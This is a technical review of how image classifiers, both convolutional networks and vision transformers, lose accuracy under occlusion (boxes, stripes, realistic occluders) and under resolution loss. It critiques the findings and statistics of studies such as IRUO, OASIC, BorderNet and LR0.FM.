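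Swin-B with Mixup scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2% at the three occlusion levels, while the remaining participants averaged 94.7%, 86.2% and 80.0%. The gap grows from 0.7 points without occlusion to 2.8 points when more than half of the object is hidden. With 184 images per level, the standard error of the gap is around 3 points, so the best model may have been as accurate as people.

Merging similar classes, such as "bird", "parrot" and "poultry", barely changed the gap, although the people might have been at a disadvantage if they couldn't tell such classes apart. The gap was minimal in a further test with solid grey boxes that hid a large part of the object, but not with lines and grids.

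### Do artificial occluders rank models correctly?

Black boxes are cheap and easy to control, so it would be useful if they put models in the same order as real occluders do. Kassaw and colleagues examined this with a Friedman test, which treats each type of occluder as a judge that ranks the models. They had n = 6 judges (the real occluders and the five artificial kinds) and k = 14 models. If R is the sum of a model's six ranks, the test statistic is

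Q = 12 / (n · k · (k + 1)) × Σ R² − 3n(k + 1)

with the sum taken over all models. If the rankings had nothing in common, Q would average 13 and exceed 22.4 only 5% of the time. If all six were identical, it would be 78. The measured values were 71.0 for objects up to half hidden and 65.5 for those more than half hidden, so the judges largely agreed.

This is weaker support for artificial occluders than it looks. The test only rules out that the rankings are unrelated. Agreement was also easy to reach, because 10 of the 14 models are versions of ResNeXt, DeiT or Swin, and these three families differ widely in accuracy. The test can also miss differences in how individual models rank. ViT-B ranked eighth under light real occlusion and eleventh under heavy real occlusion, but last under every artificial occluder at both levels.

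In the rankings that Kassaw and colleagues publish for heavily occluded objects, the order of models under black boxes has a correlation of about 0.95 with the order under real occluders, where 1 would mean the same order. For zebra-print boxes, the correlation is only 0.63. Ranking the models by clean accuracy, which requires no occluders, gives a correlation of 0.93. For these 14 models, black boxes were therefore barely better than clean accuracy at predicting the ranking under real occluders.

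### Why ResNet-50 collapses in one test and not in the other

ResNet-50 was at chance level with half of each ImageNet picture blacked out, but it recognised 54% of IRUO objects when a black box hid more than half of the object. One difference is that IRUO has 23 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. Having more classes makes mistakes on ImageNet more likely, but it can't explain a fall to chance, because DeiT-S got 70% right on ImageNet under the same occlusion. Enough of each picture must have remained to tell most of the classes apart.

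The arrangement of the black areas is a better explanation. When PatchDrop blacks out 98 of the 196 squares at random, it creates about 2,900 pixels of edge between black and picture. A single square of the same area has a perimeter of about 630 pixels. Missingness bias is strong when small black squares are scattered over an image and much weaker when there is a single box. ResNet-50's result with IRUO's black boxes shows that the colour black alone doesn't make the model's accuracy collapse.

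The two tests also define severity differently. IRUO's levels measure how much of the object is hidden, so much of the background may remain visible and provide useful clues, such as the water around a fish. PatchDrop removes parts of both the object and the background.

ResNet-50's score of 0.1% is therefore a fair measure of how it reacts to scattered black squares, but a poor guide to how it would handle a post in front of a dog. A direct test would cover half of each ImageNet picture with one large square. Naseer and colleagues' closest test used a 4-by-4 grid, and ResNet-50 trailed by much less there.

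### Architecture or training?

The ResNet-50 and DeiT in the comparison differed in both architecture and training augmentation. DeiT's standard training includes random erasing, which covers rectangles of the training images, as well as Mixup and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. The ResNet-50 was trained without any such augmentation. DeiT may be robust because it is a transformer or because it was trained on damaged images.

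One experiment by Naseer and colleagues removes most of this difference. They trained DeiT models and a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in artistic styles, without using any of these image changes for the DeiT models. The DeiT models were still more robust to PatchDrop, which suggests that architecture matters. Jain and colleagues' comparison also suggests this, since ViT-S was more robust to blackened pixels than a ResNet-50 trained with the same simple image changes. But the DeiT-S trained on repainted images did worse than the ResNet-50 on the other corruptions in ImageNet-C, with a mean corruption error of 84.0% compared with 77.3%. This DeiT-S was also a weak classifier, with an accuracy of 52.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

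IRUO makes the opposite comparison, between two models with essentially the same architecture but different training, ViT-B and DeiT-B. With a black box over up to half of the object, DeiT-B scored 86.2% and ViT-B 36.7%, so a transformer architecture clearly doesn't guarantee high accuracy under occlusion. Training may not explain the entire 50-point gap, though. ViT-B scored far below even VGG-16, so something specific to its fine-tuning may have contributed. With real occluders, the gap was only 7 points.

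Convolutional networks can also learn from incomplete pictures. Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, put two copies of every training image into each batch, one whole and one with squares of a 4-by-4 grid randomly replaced by the mean colour. Hiding an average of half the squares raised ResNet-50's accuracy on whole images from 76.4% to 77.0%. Earlier attempts at training with occlusion had generally failed to improve ImageNet accuracy, and without the paired copies ResNet-50 mostly did worse than with ordinary training. AlexNet, a much weaker network, didn't benefit. These tests used whole images, so they don't measure how robust the network becomes to occlusion.

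Kassaw and colleagues tested ResNeXt-50 with and without CutMix, a training method that pastes patterned rectangles into pictures. CutMix helped mainly when the occluder was also a patterned rectangle. With zebra-print boxes over more than half of the object, it raised accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4%. Accuracy fell slightly with black boxes, from 57.4% to 55.6%, and with real occluders, from 49.6% to 48.0%.

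Architecture and training both affect how much accuracy a classifier loses to artificial squares. The evidence that transformers tolerate occlusion better is much weaker for real occluders, because the models in IRUO lost similar amounts of accuracy and differed mainly in their accuracy before occlusion.

### Changing only the training

Work from 2026 has largely moved on from comparing architectures. Two of the new studies keep the transformer fixed and change how it learns.

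Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, start from DINOv2, a method for training vision transformers without labels. They found that the extra token that summarises the image relies on a few telling squares, such as an animal's eyes or mouth. Their analysis of the final attention layer gives a reason. If token i contributes a value vᵢ to the summary and receives a share πᵢ of the attention, the training signal that reaches vᵢ from the image-level loss L is

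∂L/∂vᵢ = πᵢ · g

where g is the same for all tokens. A token with 5% of the attention gets ten times as strong a signal as one with 0.5%, so the neglected parts of the picture learn little about what the whole picture shows. In a trained model, attention and the strength of the signal had a rank correlation of 0.925.

CODI gives the neglected tokens a training signal that doesn't depend on attention. A "student" network learns to predict a target for each hidden square, which is 90% a "teacher" network's output for that square and 10% the teacher's output for the whole image.

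To test the models on ImageNet, Dai and colleagues masked squares at random and labelled each picture by a vote among the most similar training images. CODI was more accurate than DINOv2 at every masking level from 0% to 90%, and its lead grew with the share of squares masked. On whole images the lead was only 0.2 to 0.8 points, depending on model size. CODI also did better when the masks removed the squares that received the most attention, but this result is harder to interpret if each model's own attention determined its masks.

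Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation*, compare three ways of training the same kind of image encoder on 11.3 million captioned pictures. Ordinary CLIP training matches whole pictures to their captions. CLIP-M does the same with some tokens removed, and the share removed tends to rise during training. DREAM also learns to generate the missing parts. Each model then classified ImageNet pictures by choosing the class name that fitted best.

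CLIP-M and DREAM were both more accurate than CLIP once more than 20% of the tokens were missing, at first by only about 0.7%. DREAM was more accurate than CLIP-M at every level. With more than 80% missing, DREAM was over 6.2 times as accurate as CLIP, but such a ratio can be large just because CLIP's accuracy is close to chance.

DREAM's test drops tokens, so its results are weak evidence about visible occluders. The remaining tokens may also contain information about their dropped neighbours, because a separate network compresses the whole picture into tokens before any are dropped.

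Masked autoencoders learn by reconstructing images from which typically 75% of the squares are missing. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, fine-tuned one as a classifier and then masked the squares it attended to most. Accuracy stayed high with half of the squares masked, dropped sharply once more than 60% were masked, and was still 60.8% with 90% masked. The cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the masked and whole images (1 means they point in the same direction) was 0.85 with 50% masked and 0.67 with 90%.

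The score of 60.8% is well above DeiT-B's 37% at the same coverage, even though the masks targeted the most important squares. But it comes from only ten ImageNet classes with 50 images each, and some, such as "balloon" and "mosque", are easy to tell apart. Shrivastava and colleagues also didn't run the occlusion test on a transformer without masked training, so we can't tell from this result how much that training helped.

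### Occluders that distract

An occluder can lower accuracy by hiding part of the object and by adding a distracting pattern. A plain black or grey square only hides. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, separated the two effects with photographs of 196 types of car. They covered the cars with irregular, cloud-shaped masks filled with plain grey, smoke, foliage or rubble. A classifier built on DINOv2 and trained on unoccluded cars lost more accuracy to foliage and rubble than to smoke or grey. Masks with different fills can hide the same parts of a car, so the extra loss comes from the occluder's pattern.

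Attention maps showed that the classifier still focused on the visible parts of the car when the occluder was grey, but its attention often moved to the occluder when that was foliage or rubble. This limits the explanation Naseer and colleagues proposed, because a transformer can ignore plainly empty tokens but not occluders in general.

A patch's pattern affects some models much more than others, so testing with only black boxes can hide large differences between them. In IRUO, DeiT-B and Swin-B had similar accuracy when black boxes covered more than half of the object (74.8% and 78.5%). With zebra-print boxes instead, DeiT-B's accuracy fell to 35.9%, while Swin-B's fell only to 76.2%.

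OASIC is a method for dealing with both effects:

1. A detector compares the picture with unoccluded reference cars and marks every area that doesn't fit.
2. The program paints those areas grey.
3. It estimates how much of the picture is occluded.
4. It chooses a classifier trained for about that amount of occlusion.

The last step is useful because no single classifier was best at every occlusion level. Each did best near the highest coverage it was trained on. Gijzen and colleagues summarise accuracy over all levels as the area under the accuracy curve. On this measure, OASIC scored 23.7 higher than a classifier trained on unoccluded cars and 18.5 higher than one trained on cars behind foliage.

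Painting over the occluder can help only by removing a distraction, because it adds no information about the car. The step also requires finding the occluder, which becomes harder as the occluder grows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.94 when rubble covered 20% of the picture and 0.58 when it covered 80%. For foliage, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.67.

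## What stripe masking does to accuracy

A square that covers half of a photograph may hide a dog's head completely, while stripes that cover the same area are spread over the whole dog. On a 224-pixel image, black stripes 4 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart leave about half of the head, legs and tail visible, in strips no more than 4 pixels wide.

The stripes also break up the dog's outline. Contours that cross them become rows of short dashes, and a thin contour parallel to them can disappear behind a single stripe. The stripes add about 12,300 pixels of false edge, compared with about 630 around the square.

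These false edges repeat at regular intervals, which gives them a frequency of their own. A mask of vertical stripes with coverage c that repeats every P pixels is a sum of waves:

m(t) = c + Σ (2/πn) · sin(πnc) · cos(2πnt/P), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Here t is the horizontal distance from the middle of a stripe. At 50% coverage, the first wave accounts for 81% of the mask's variance. With 4-pixel stripes, its frequency is 28 cycles across the image. On a photograph with a mean brightness of 0.45, this wave adds a variance of about 0.04. In an idealised photograph with equal variance in every octave, the real detail in that octave has a variance of only about 0.009. A classifier that relies on texture therefore receives a false texture with more than four times the variance of the real fur or grass at the same scale. A single square, by contrast, adds mostly very low frequencies.

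Stripes could therefore be easier than a square for a model that can join up the visible pieces, and harder for one that responds to the false texture. Researchers have tested stripes far less than patches. Nobody seems to have published a stripe version of PatchDrop that tests many ordinary classifiers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or a comparable test of missing sensor lines. The direct evidence is mainly a comparison between one transformer and a few people, a test of nine models on roughly 540 vehicle photographs, and work on small networks that classify images 28 pixels wide.

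### Lines, grids and small squares on photographs

Kassaw and colleagues made the IRUO-Diffuse test images by adding grey occluders to the unobstructed objects in IRUO. One experiment compared solid boxes with lines and grids, at right angles or oblique, with random widths and spacings. Coverage bands ranged from 10–30% to 70–90%. A second experiment used regular patterns of squares with sides of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, at coverages of 25%, 50% and 75%.

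They define the diffuseness of an occluder as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are still visible. If only the four nearest neighbours count, diffuseness is 100% for a checkerboard of 1-pixel squares, 25% for 4-pixel squares and 6% for 16-pixel squares. For stripes w pixels wide it is 1/(2w), so 4-pixel stripes are as diffuse as a checkerboard of 8-pixel squares.

In each experiment, Kassaw and colleagues had five people label 50 images each and compared their accuracy with that of Swin, the most accurate model tested. The paper plots the accuracies without listing them. Swin almost matched people when solid boxes covered the images. With lines and grids at the highest coverage, the gap was about 9 percentage points larger. In the second experiment, Swin fell further behind people with squares of 4 pixels or less than with squares of 8 pixels or more. With 16-pixel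 squares, Swin and people were almost equally accurate.

The human accuracy estimates in this comparison are imprecise. If the 250 images in the first experiment were split evenly, each combination of pattern and coverage had about 20, which gives human accuracy for each combination a standard error of around 10 percentage points. The 9-point result could therefore be due to chance, but it is more credible because the second experiment, which used different images, had a result in the same direction.

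Kassaw and colleagues suggest that occluders smaller than a token contaminate every token, so a transformer has no clean ones to attend to. Attention maps from ViT-B, which has 16-pixel tokens, support this. The model attended strongly to the visible parts of the object when the squares were large and much less when they were small. The explanation fits Swin less well. Its tokens are only 4 pixels wide, so 4-pixel squares aligned with its grid would leave many tokens intact, yet this size was harmful. Either resizing moved the squares off the grid or something else, such as the false texture, also matters.

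The paper also states that diffuse occluders are especially harmful to convolutional networks, but its experiments with them compare only Swin with people.

### Bars compared with one large block

Van Woerden and colleagues compared different kinds of model, which IRUO-Diffuse does not do. They tested nine CLIP models on 18 types of military vehicle, matching the coverage of each occluder exactly. Besides their six vertical bars, they used a solid block that grew from the left edge of the image and simulated rain made of many thin, nearly vertical streaks.

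The score is the average accuracy over all coverages from 0% to 100%, divided by clean accuracy. The table shows five of the models. RN50x4 is a convolutional network and the others are transformers. The three PE-Core models were trained with a newer method and have 90 million, 320 million and 1.9 billion parameters.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Score, block | Score, six bars | Score, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
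| RN50x4 | 34.8% | 72% | 50% | 33% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| PE-Core, small | 70.5% | 69% | 60% | 44% |
| PE-Core, medium | 81.0% | 79% | 81% | 62% |
| PE-Core, large | 88.5% | 79% | 84% | 69% |

The bars hurt the smaller models much more than the block did, but the two larger PE-Core models did slightly better with the bars than with the block. At high coverage, the block hides nearly the whole vehicle, while the bars leave narrow slits spread across it, which the medium model could evidently use. When bars covered about 80% of the picture and each slit showed only about 3% of the picture's width, the medium model still classified about 59% of the vehicles correctly, compared with about 21% at the same coverage of rain.

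Model size may not be the reason. The larger PE-Core models also take larger input images (336 and 448 pixels, compared with 224), so each slit contains more pixels. Another transformer, with 632 million parameters and 336-pixel images, still did worse with bars (72%) than with the block (77%).

RN50x4 and ViT-B/16 are a fairer comparison because they have the same accuracy on clean images and similar numbers of parameters. ViT-B/16, the transformer, led by 22 points with thin rain streaks but by less than 5 with bars. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test once, on about 30 images per vehicle type, so a 5-point difference could be chance, but the 22-point lead is too large to dismiss that way.

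### Regular overlays and moving objects

Some regular patterns barely affect people but cause image classifiers to make errors. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Six people averaged more than 93% accuracy at every opacity. At the highest opacity, about 50%, even the best models misclassified roughly 13% of the images that people classified correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 already did badly at 25% opacity.

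Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on images with a similar pattern brought it close to human accuracy. The improvement extended to patterns of other shapes, scales and rotations but not to new colours, so a network trained on black stripes may still fail on white ones. These overlays are semi-transparent, which makes them a weaker test than opaque stripes.

When an object moves behind a fence or a bush, different parts of it come into view over time. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) shift the frames of a video so that the object stays in one place, then average them, which makes the object clearer and blurs the occluder. They tested this on synthetic videos of a cartoon ape behind randomly placed triangles that imitate foliage. In the hardest set, the triangles hid about 91% of the image in each frame,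 but 84% of the ape's pixels were visible in at least one of roughly 26 frames. At about 90% occlusion, classifying the averaged image instead of a single frame cut the error rate by 68%. Tests on single photographs therefore leave out information that a camera could gather by watching a moving object.

### Striped digits

The most detailed tests of stripe width and spacing use very small images. In 2025, Coutinho and colleagues tested three versions of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on striped digits from the MNIST dataset. The first was the plain network, and the second, BorderNet, had four extra 7-by-7-pixel filters at the start. Each filter had a 3-pixel line of ones on a background of zeros, and the lines ran horizontally, vertically and along the two diagonals. The third version had four extra filters of the same size with random values, to check whether any gain came merely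 from the added parameters. All three trained only on clean digits.

BorderNet's filters imitate the way the visual cortex is thought to continue a contour behind an occluder. BorderNet was more accurate than both other networks for most of the 100 combinations of stripe width and spacing, and was less accurate only when the stripes hid most of the digit. But the paper doesn't report training the networks more than once, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

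Blurring may also explain the gains more simply. The mathematical model behind BorderNet measures how brightness changes across a contour, which requires both positive and negative weights. But the filters have only zeros and ones, so each adds up the pixels along a short line. This bridges gaps narrower than the filter, but it is also a kind of blurring. A fourth network with ordinary blur filters would have shown whether the filters' orientations matter.

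A follow-up by Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2026), *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images*, reports averages over 100 cycles and adds two datasets, EMNIST (more handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). It omits the network with random filters. Each table cell gives the plain network's accuracy, then BorderNet's.

| Width and spacing in pixels | Coverage | MNIST | EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
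|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 97.4%, 97.4% | 98.9%, 98.5% | 84.8%, 85.3% |
| 2 and 4 | 33% | 93.9%, 96.0% | 96.2%, 97.6% | 82.2%, 77.4% |
| 3 and 3 | 50% | 78.8%, 83.9% | 84.3%, 89.1% | 68.9%, 68.3% |
| 5 and 3 | 63% | 41.9%, 42.6% | 41.2%, 60.3% | 36.2%, 37.5% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 35.4%, 31.3% | 32.2%, 47.7% | 35.4%, 38.5% |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 17.8%, 24.2% | 28.2%, 32.6% | 17.0%, 30.9% |

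The table doesn't fully support Coutinho and colleagues' description of the improvement as consistent except under severe occlusion. On clothing, BorderNet was almost 5 points worse with stripes that covered only a third of the image. With 5-pixel stripes 3 pixels apart, it gained 19 points on one set of digits and less than 1 on the other. If the networks were trained afresh in every cycle, chance can't explain such a difference, and the benefit of the filters must depend heavily on the dataset.

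The plain network's results are more informative about stripes in general. With nominal coverage held at 50%, its accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.4% with 1-pixel stripes to 17.8% with 10-pixel stripes. Accuracy was much higher than that, at 57.3%, with 4-pixel stripes 1 pixel apart, even though they cover 80% of the image. Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to how harmful a stripe mask is.

Fine stripes were the easiest on the digits, whereas on photographs fine patterns caused the most trouble for Swin relative to people. Narrow black stripes remove only small parts of a digit's white strokes and don't show against the black background. A 10-pixel stripe covers more than a third of the picture's width and can remove a whole loop of an 8. On a photograph, a fine stripe pattern adds edges almost everywhere, so the digit results are a poor guide to the effect of stripe width there.

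### One visible band

Column ablation is an extreme form of stripe masking that hides everything except one vertical band. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) trained networks on such bands to defend against an attacker who can change every pixel in a small square. The network classifies the image once for each possible position of the band, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

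An altered square m pixels on a side can touch at most m + s − 1 of the bands, where s is now the width of the visible band. Each band it touches can take one vote from the leading label and give one to a rival. The answer therefore can't change if the leader is ahead by more than

2(m + s − 1)

votes. For a 5-pixel square and 4-pixel bands on CIFAR-10, that is 16 of 32 votes. With these settings, the vote was right on 83.8% of test images, and on 57.6% it was both right and guaranteed to stay right.

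Salman, Jain and colleagues compared convolutional networks and transformers in this role on ImageNet in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021). They trained every model on bands 19 pixels wide, which leave 8.5% of the image visible. The last column gives the share of images for which the vote is correct and no change within a 32-pixel square can alter it.

| Model | Ordinary training, whole image | Vote over 19-pixel bands | Vote over 37-pixel bands | Guaranteed, 19-pixel bands |
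|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 63.5% | 67.1% | 31.6% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 67.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 38.3% |

ViT-S's 63.5% accuracy comes from a vote across 224 overlapping bands that together cover the whole picture. A few informative bands can outvote others that show only grass, so 63.5% is not the model's accuracy on a single band. But the vote can only be this accurate if narrow bands often contain enough to identify one of 1,000 classes. On single bands, ViT-S was up to 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50.

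The shape of the visible area also affects accuracy. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi found that a network was substantially more accurate with a band visible than with a square block of slightly more pixels. A band from top to bottom usually crosses the digit, while a block may show only background. Splitting the band made little difference. With two separate 1-pixel columns visible, the vote was right on 96.5% of the digits, against 96.8% for one 2-pixel column.

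Because these networks were trained on the same kind of mask, their results show how much useful information a band contains, not how an ordinary classifier would react to one. Training also made the method of hiding pixels matter much less. When Salman and colleagues dropped the fully masked tokens instead of processing them, the transformers' accuracy barely changed.

The transformers' lead was partly due to the choice of band width. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel bands, its guaranteed accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, only 6 points below ViT-S. ViT-S gained little from wider bands.

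## What resolution loss does to accuracy

Down-up sampling shrinks an image and then enlarges it, which removes detail from the whole picture, starting with the finest. The smaller the shrunken image, the more detail is lost. The table applies when the tester enlarges each shrunken image back to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Small image | Pixel values kept | Width of one small pixel after enlarging | Finest repeating pattern that survives |
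|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 33% | 1.75 pixels | one cycle in 3.5 pixels |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | 3.5 pixels | one cycle in 7 pixels |
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 7 pixels | one cycle in 14 pixels |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 14 pixels | one cycle in 28 pixels |

Suppose a dog fills half the width of the picture, or 112 pixels. Tufts of fur that repeat every 5 pixels are still visible in the 128-pixel version but not in the 64-pixel one. An eye 8 pixels wide shrinks to about two pixels at 64 and one at 32. At 16, the whole dog is 8 pixels wide, which is still enough to show a brown body with a head at one end and a green lawn behind it. The outline blurs but stays in the same place, and it lasts longest because it is a strong contrast that extends over many pixels.

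### Lost information and mismatch

A classifier may fail on a picture that has been downsampled and then upsampled either because the detail it needs is gone or because the picture looks unlike anything in its training data, even though enough detail remains. The input is still full size, so a vision transformer gets its usual 196 tokens, and the dog has its usual size and position. But if the picture was reduced to 16 pixels a side, each 16-pixel-wide token contains little more than one colour with a gentle gradient, and few training photographs are that smooth all over.

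The accuracy drop is the sum of these two effects:

clean accuracy − low-resolution accuracy = (clean accuracy − A*) + (A* − low-resolution accuracy)

Here A* is the accuracy that the same kind of model could reach if trained for the low resolution. The first bracket is the drop caused by lost information, and the second is the drop caused by mismatch. Nobody knows A* exactly, but if changing the model or its training raises accuracy on the small images, mismatch must have caused at least as much of the drop as the change recovers.

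In *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026) write a full-resolution image as the enlarged small image plus a residual containing everything that shrinking removed. Adding low-resolution images to the training set helped both a vision transformer and a convolutional network when full-resolution images were scarce. The enlarged small image therefore contains information about the label that both kinds of model can learn to use. They tested on full-resolution images, so their results don't give A*.

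A resolution mismatch can lower accuracy even when no information is lost. In *Spread Too Thin* (2026), a vision transformer scored 81.2% on 224-pixel images, 77.7% on 448-pixel versions of the same photographs and 56.5% on 896-pixel versions. Rescaling its attention, without any training, raised the 896-pixel score to 68.1%. Larger inputs produce more tokens, but down-up sampling does not, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to down-up sampling tests.

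*ODF-Net* (2026), which modifies two ResNets and trains them without corrupted images, provides more direct evidence. Accuracy on pixelated CIFAR-10 images rose by 9.5 points for one network and 10.5 for the other, so mismatch had lowered accuracy by at least that much. However, part of the gain may come from better handling of the sharp block edges in this benchmark's pixelated images.

Training and testing at the same low resolution removes the mismatch. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) does this with a ResNet-50 that identifies which image generator made a picture. Its accuracy was 100% with 32-by-32-pixel images, 99.2% with 8-by-8 and 84.7% with 2-by-2. Generators may differ in their typical colours, which remain however much an image is shrunk, so these results don't indicate how well a network could recognise an object, such as a dog, in a 2-by-2 image.

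### Accuracy from 128 pixels down to 16

*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of resolution loss. It covers 10 foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks. All ten learned from images paired with text, and they come in 66 versions, or backbones, that differ in size and training. The 15 test datasets include ImageNet, four variants of it, and sets of textures, food, cars, aircraft, pets and satellite photographs.

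None of the models received extra training on these datasets. They classify a picture by choosing the class whose description, such as "a photo of a beagle", best matches the picture. Pathak and colleagues shrank each picture to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels with bicubic interpolation, then enlarged it to the model's usual input size.

The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 datasets for three models with about 150 million parameters each.

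| Model | 224 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 69.6% | 68.8% | 65.2% | 53.5% | 28.1% |
| MetaCLIP | 69.4% | 68.5% | 62.9% | 47.0% | 23.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 70.4% | 68.3% | 63.6% | 49.8% | 24.8% |

Shrinking images to 128 pixels discards two thirds of the pixel values but lowers accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. Each further halving lowers accuracy by more than the one before, and the step from 32 to 16 pixels lowers it by about 25 points. Detail too fine for a 224-pixel image seems to matter even less. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), the transformer DINOv3-B reached 83.6% on ImageNet with 256-pixel images and 84.1% with 768-pixel ones, which have nine times as many pixels. Each size had its own newly trained final layer, which limits any mismatch between the model and the image size.

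Image classifiers can still make fine distinctions at low resolution. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, Pathak and colleagues report that EVA-CLIP's accuracy was 82.5% at 32 pixels and 51.8% at 16. Guessing would give 2.7%. Coat colour and body shape are presumably enough to identify many of the breeds.

Some of the wrong answers also make sense. Pathak and colleagues show EVA-CLIP confusing a wild boar with a pig and a bubble with a balloon. ResNet-50's answer of "crossword puzzle" for a picture with scattered black squares was much further off. The EVA-CLIP errors are selected examples, though, and the paper doesn't count how often such near misses occur.

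### Which models keep more of their accuracy

Larger models kept more of their accuracy on average, while the amount of computation per image had little effect. The original CLIP models allow a cleaner comparison than the full set of 66 because they all learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs. The middle columns show retained accuracy averaged over the 15 datasets, and the last column shows the paper's own score, explained below.

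| CLIP model | Parameters | 64 pixels | 32 pixels | 16 pixels | Weighted score, 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 102 million | 70% | 33% | 10% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50x64 | 623 million | 79% | 44% | 12% | 14.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 83% | 53% | 21% | 19.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 87% | 63% | 26% | 18.2% |

ViT-B/16 retains more accuracy than a ResNet with four times as many parameters, so size alone can't explain the transformers' advantage. That advantage may not extend to every kind of image. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) tests blur on 40-pixel images of cells. Accuracy hardly changed under mild blur but fell quickly beyond a threshold. Vision transformers were the most accurate models with and without blur, but they had the steepest drops.

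The amount of training data mattered less than its source. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs, generally did better than models trained on the larger LAION-2B. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, did worse than its data size would suggest. Pathak and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. They didn't measure quality, however, and acknowledge that they lack a detailed analysis of the training collections. The comparison shows that more data doesn't guarantee robustness, but not which property of DataComp-1B helps.

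Models fine-tuned for a particular task did worse, as did models with larger inputs, such as 336 pixels. Pathak and colleagues suggest that larger inputs reduce accuracy because they require more interpolation. Each pixel of an image 16 pixels wide becomes a block 21 pixels wide in a 336-pixel input, compared with 14 in a 224-pixel input, so the enlarged image is smoother.

### Weighted Aggregated Robustness

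Pathak and colleagues devised a score called Weighted Aggregated Robustness (WAR) to deal with two problems caused by averaging retained accuracy over many datasets.

One problem with a simple average of retained accuracy across datasets is that a model that was close to guessing from the start can appear robust. ALBEF, one of the ten foundation models, got 2.7% right on a dataset of 100 aircraft types and 1.0% after the images were shrunk to 16 pixels. Guessing would also get 1.0%, yet ALBEF's retained accuracy is 37%. The other problem is that most datasets rank the models in much the same order, so they dominate the average. The ranking by simple average correlated at 0.99 with the ranking on ImageNet but only 0.26 with the ranking on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs.

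The score takes three steps:

1. Compute the retained accuracy for each dataset.
2. Multiply the result by 1 − e^(−200·E²), where E is full-resolution accuracy minus the chance level. This factor is close to 0 if the model was nearly guessing to begin with, and close to 1 otherwise.
3. Take a weighted average over the datasets. An optimisation program chooses the weights so that the final ranking of the 66 models agrees as well as possible with the rankings on five datasets: ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, a texture dataset, EuroSAT and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard ResNet-50 gets wrong.

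For ALBEF on aircraft, E is 0.017 and the factor is 0.056, which reduces the 37% to 2.1%. The weights raise the correlation with EuroSAT from 0.26 to 0.49 and lower the correlation with ImageNet from 0.99 to 0.93.

WAR introduces distortions of its own. EuroSAT, ImageNet-A and the aircraft dataset together receive 62% of the total weight, and ImageNet about 3%. The correction for guessing also uses only full-resolution accuracy, so a model that does well at full resolution but falls to chance on EuroSAT's ten classes at low resolution still gets credit for its guesses. This may be why WAR gives the smallest CLIP ResNet almost the same score as ViT-L/14 at 16 pixels, although ViT-L/14 retains two and a half times as much of its accuracy on average. Pathak and colleagues warn that WAR may not reflect true robustness and recommend it for comparing models.

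### Adding trainable tokens to a frozen model

Pathak and colleagues compared EVA-CLIP's layers at each low resolution with its layers at 224 pixels. The early layers differed more than the deeper ones, which is plausible because early layers respond to the fine local patterns that shrinking removes.

Their remedy, LR-TK0, leaves all the model's weights as they are and adds a trainable list of numbers to each token, once at the start and again before every transformer block. Training works as follows:

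1. An image generator makes about 30 pictures for each of 7,000 captions. None come from the test datasets.
2. The program shrinks each picture to a random size between 16 and 128 pixels.
3. The original model, without the additions, summarises the full-resolution picture.
4. The model with the additions summarises both versions, and training adjusts only the added numbers until both summaries match the original model's.

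The method needs no labels. The table gives its effect on average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Lost at 32 pixels | Regained | Lost at 16 pixels | Regained | Cost at full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 16.1 | 0.6 | 41.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 22.4 | 4.0 | 46.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 20.6 | 0.1 | 45.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

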